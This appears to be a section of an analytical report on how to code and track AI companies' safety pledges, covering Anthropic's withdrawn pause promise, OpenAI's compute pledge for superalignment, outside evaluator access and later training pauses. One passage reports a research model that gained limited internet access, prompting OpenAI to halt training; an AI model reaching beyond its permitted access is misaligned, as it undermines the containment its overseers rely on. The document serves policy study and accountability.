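| If rivals are careless | No change, except in an extreme emergency | It may lower its own safeguards | It has no duty to delay |
| Force of the pause promise | Commits | Commits, with an escape clause | Commits in two narrow situations |

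The 2026 version also shifts the burden of proof, so it no longer requires restraint when rivals' conduct is unknown. Under the 2025 text, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards high unless a rival's conduct gave it a reason to lower them. Now it has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" of its own lead or "strong evidence" about its rivals' safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

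Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had often left models in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could show neither that they were dangerous nor that they were safe. Governments had moved slowly. One company might not be able to put some of the safeguards for future models in place alone. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

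### Broken, kept or withdrawn

Whether Anthropic broke its promise to pause depends on what people took that promise to be. On a strict reading, Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to act on it. There is no public evidence that the condition for a pause was met while the promise was in force. When Anthropic decided in May 2025 that its models needed the next level of safeguards, it had them ready. Since 2023, the policy had also included a procedure for changing it with board approval.

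Many people had understood the policy as a stronger commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepted that the company was responsible for this. One reader commented on the LessWrong post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

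The critics have a good case about trust, even if the strict reading is correct. The value of a promise to pause depends on whether it changes what a company does when pausing would hurt its business, and the company withdrew this one before that could be tested. Coding it as "kept" would be as misleading as coding it as "broken", so it needs a third code, "withdrawn before it applied".

Williams and Freund had already thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and they concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also write that the old wording gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. If so, a firm promise can make the company's own reports about whether a threshold has been reached less reliable, which is a problem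 for anyone who uses those reports to judge compliance.

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic added a softer statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. It could keep that promise by considering a pause and deciding against it, so the code for pausing is only "acknowledges".

### Smaller promises in the same policy

The policy and its updates contain smaller promises that get less attention than the pause promise but are easier to check. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. A year later, it disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. The delay was a trivial breach of a firm promise, and it could be identified only because the promise specified a number,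 whereas a promise to test "regularly" would have been too vague to check.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic kept this promise the first time it applied, publishing the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

Pledges with weaker wording were kept at least as well. The February 2026 policy came with a "roadmap" of safety goals, which Anthropic called "not hard commitments". By 2 April it had met two of them, launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Under the codebook, these goals are coded as "intends", one step below the promise to pause. But Anthropic had chosen goals it thought achievable, and it may have been close to finishing both when it announced them.

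### The other companies' promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as their models approached danger thresholds. According to the institute's summary, reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The finding is right about Anthropic but needs more detail for the others, because the four companies had not made the same promise.

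OpenAI weakened its promise but did not drop it. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could continue developing a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, which ruled out "critical". The April 2025 version still required a halt at "critical" but made the halt easier to end, and it added an escape clause in case rivals were less careful.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to put development or deployment on hold if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, or to use additional protocols instead. The framework therefore never strictly required a pause. In February 2025 the company weakened it by adding that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

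In its February 2025 framework, Meta plainly promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk Meta could not mitigate. Coders should attribute the finding about Meta to the institute until they have compared that promise with Meta's later wording.

The institute's summary adds that the companies retreated "despite calling publicly for a pause". This overstates Anthropic's essay of June 2026, in which the company only expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did too. The finding is also based on the companies' texts rather than their conduct, so it doesn't show that any of the four passed a threshold and carried on.

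### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company wrote, "We are dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. This reads as an unconditional undertaking by the company, so its code is "commits".

Precision is harder to judge. OpenAI named itself, a percentage and a period, which seems to merit the top score, but it had not published how much computing power it had secured, so an outsider could not work out what 20 per cent came to. It also didn't specify whether the team would get equal amounts of computing power each year or most of it at the end.

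The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to the promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI explained the reorganisation by telling Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's work more deeply across its research, but this did not account for the missing computing power.

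The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still claim to have used the promised computing power for other safety research. "Reportedly unmet" is still the fairest code, because OpenAI announced the computing power together with a particular team and research programme. Counting later use under a broad definition of alignment would change the promise after the fact.

### Outside evaluators arrive

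The promises that Amodei and Altman made on 12 September 2026, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", have a better record so far.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

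OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Within about five weeks, Anthropic had delivered what Amodei described. It has kept the promise so far, but because the promise was for something "ongoing", coders should check again in a year. OpenAI has at least partly kept its promise. Four organisations may together see more than one does, but an evaluator with an agreed scope could have much less freedom than an employee. Whether OpenAI is doing "the same" as Anthropic, as Altman promised, depends on what those scopes leave out.

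The limits on publication don't break either promise, because neither chief executive had promised unrestricted reports. But they make the access less useful, since the public learns little if an evaluator finds a serious problem and the company removes the key paragraph as confidential. Coders could record these limits in a separate entry for publication rights, without implying that the September statements covered them.

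### Pauses without a promise

OpenAI has also shown restraint that its public statements gave little reason to expect. The August 2026 pauses in work on Astra and other models are a mixed example, because OpenAI's framework already called for a halt at the critical level. That earlier promise, even in its weakened form, may have had some influence, but the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks before the pauses may have mattered more.

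According to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had not specifically promised to stop after such an incident. Eight days before the pause, Altman had endorsed a slowdown, but his wording did not commit the company to anything.

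Anyone using Altman's post to predict whether OpenAI would stop training that month would probably have guessed wrong. Weak wording is therefore poor evidence that a company won't act. But OpenAI paused in response to a failure of its own containment, which a company might do whatever it thought about the pace of AI development, so the pause isn't evidence that Altman's endorsement was stronger than it looked. Outsiders also depend on OpenAI's own account of what stopped and for how long.

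### What the cases have in common

| Statement | Force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards lag | Commits | Withdrew the promise in 2026, before it applied |
| Anthropic, 2023: test every three months | Commits | Finished one round three days late, then extended the interval |
| OpenAI, 2023: 20 per cent of computing power | Commits | Reportedly fell far short |
| Anthropic, at the launch of Opus 4.5: sabotage reports | Commits | Published the first one due |
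| Anthropic, February 2026: two roadmap goals | Intends | Met both by April |
| Anthropic, September 2026: evaluator access | Commits | Gave access in October |
| OpenAI, September 2026: evaluator access | Commits | Signed four agreements in November |
| OpenAI, September 2026: a slowdown | Endorses | Paused its top models for 11 days after an incident |

In this table, the pledges that were kept were not worded more firmly than those that were broken. Some statements coded "commits" were kept and others were not, while the two weaker statements were both followed by action. How much a company had to give up to keep its promise seems a better guide. Writing a report or giving six people access demands little compared with stopping development or handing over a fifth of a company's computing power. The less demanding promises also came due within weeks or months, before the company's circumstances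 had changed much.

That pattern is only a guess based on eight cases at two companies. Even if a company had kept all five of its firm promises, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate of keeping them would extend down to 48 per cent. That calculation also assumes the promises are independent, which they aren't when the same few executives make all of them.

The choice of cases is another problem. People remember the pause promise and the 20 per cent promise because both ended badly, while hardly anyone writes about a safety report that arrived on time. The same happens with election promises. In a doctoral thesis, Müller found that newspapers report 1.5 to 2 times more about broken ones than about fulfilled ones, so most of the coverage concerns broken promises even if governments keep most of them. A dataset of AI pledges built from news stories would have the same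 bias.

Unlike the governments in Linos and Pegram's study, AI companies choose their own wording. Anthropic may have been well into its talks with METR before Amodei wrote that it was committing to evaluators "now". In that case, the firm wording would have predicted the outcome correctly without causing it. That is still useful for forecasting, but it gives no reason to expect that pressing a reluctant company to replace "we aim to" with "we will" would change what it does.

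A fairer test would list promises before their outcomes are known. Researchers could record every checkable statement from ten companies over six months, code how firmly each is worded and how much the company would likely have to give up to keep it, and set a date for checking each one. They could then compare firm and weak promises that required similar sacrifices.

### Coding revisions as events

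The test would fail if a company rewrote its promises partway through and researchers read only the latest version. Someone who first read Anthropic's policy in March 2026 would have found no general promise to pause, and therefore no failure to keep one. Researchers therefore need to save a dated copy of each document when they code it, including footnotes and appendices, and check regularly for changes.

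Anthropic's policy page makes changes easier to track by linking to every version since 2023, with effective dates and short explanations. But as of May 2026, it offered marked-up comparisons only for the smaller updates, such as versions 2.2 and 3.1, and not for version 2.0, which widened the escape clause, or version 3.0, which removed the pause promise. Coders have to compare those texts themselves. Until they have, they should ignore labels such as "minor", because the company chooses those labels.

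Each revision then gets its own row in the dataset, and the old promise's code stays unchanged, with an end date added. The February 2026 rewrite would be coded as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Pausing when safeguards lag behind capabilities |
| Effective date | 24 February 2026 |
| Old code | Commits, with an escape clause |
| New code | Commits only if Anthropic leads or its rivals have strong safeguards |
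| Had the old condition been met? | No public evidence that it had |
| Company's reason | One developer can't manage the risk alone |
| Added at the same time | Regular risk reports and a public roadmap |

Recording both the date a company dropped a promise and the date it fell due helps readers judge the likely reason. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its tests for the fourth safety level before it trained any model that belonged at the third. It dropped that general rule on 31 March 2025, explaining that capabilities don't come in neat levels, and activated its third-level safeguards in May. It had described some of the next thresholds by then, so the change was less drastic than it sounds. Still, a company that drops a promise weeks before it falls due has avoided a test that was clearly coming, whereas one that drops it years ahead may have changed its mind because of something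 it learned.

Withdrawn promises also complicate any overall score. Suppose a company made ten promises, kept five, broke two and withdrew three before they took effect. It kept 71 per cent of the promises that took effect, but only 50 per cent of all ten. An analyst should publish both figures, because a company could raise the first figure just by withdrawing promises it expected to break.
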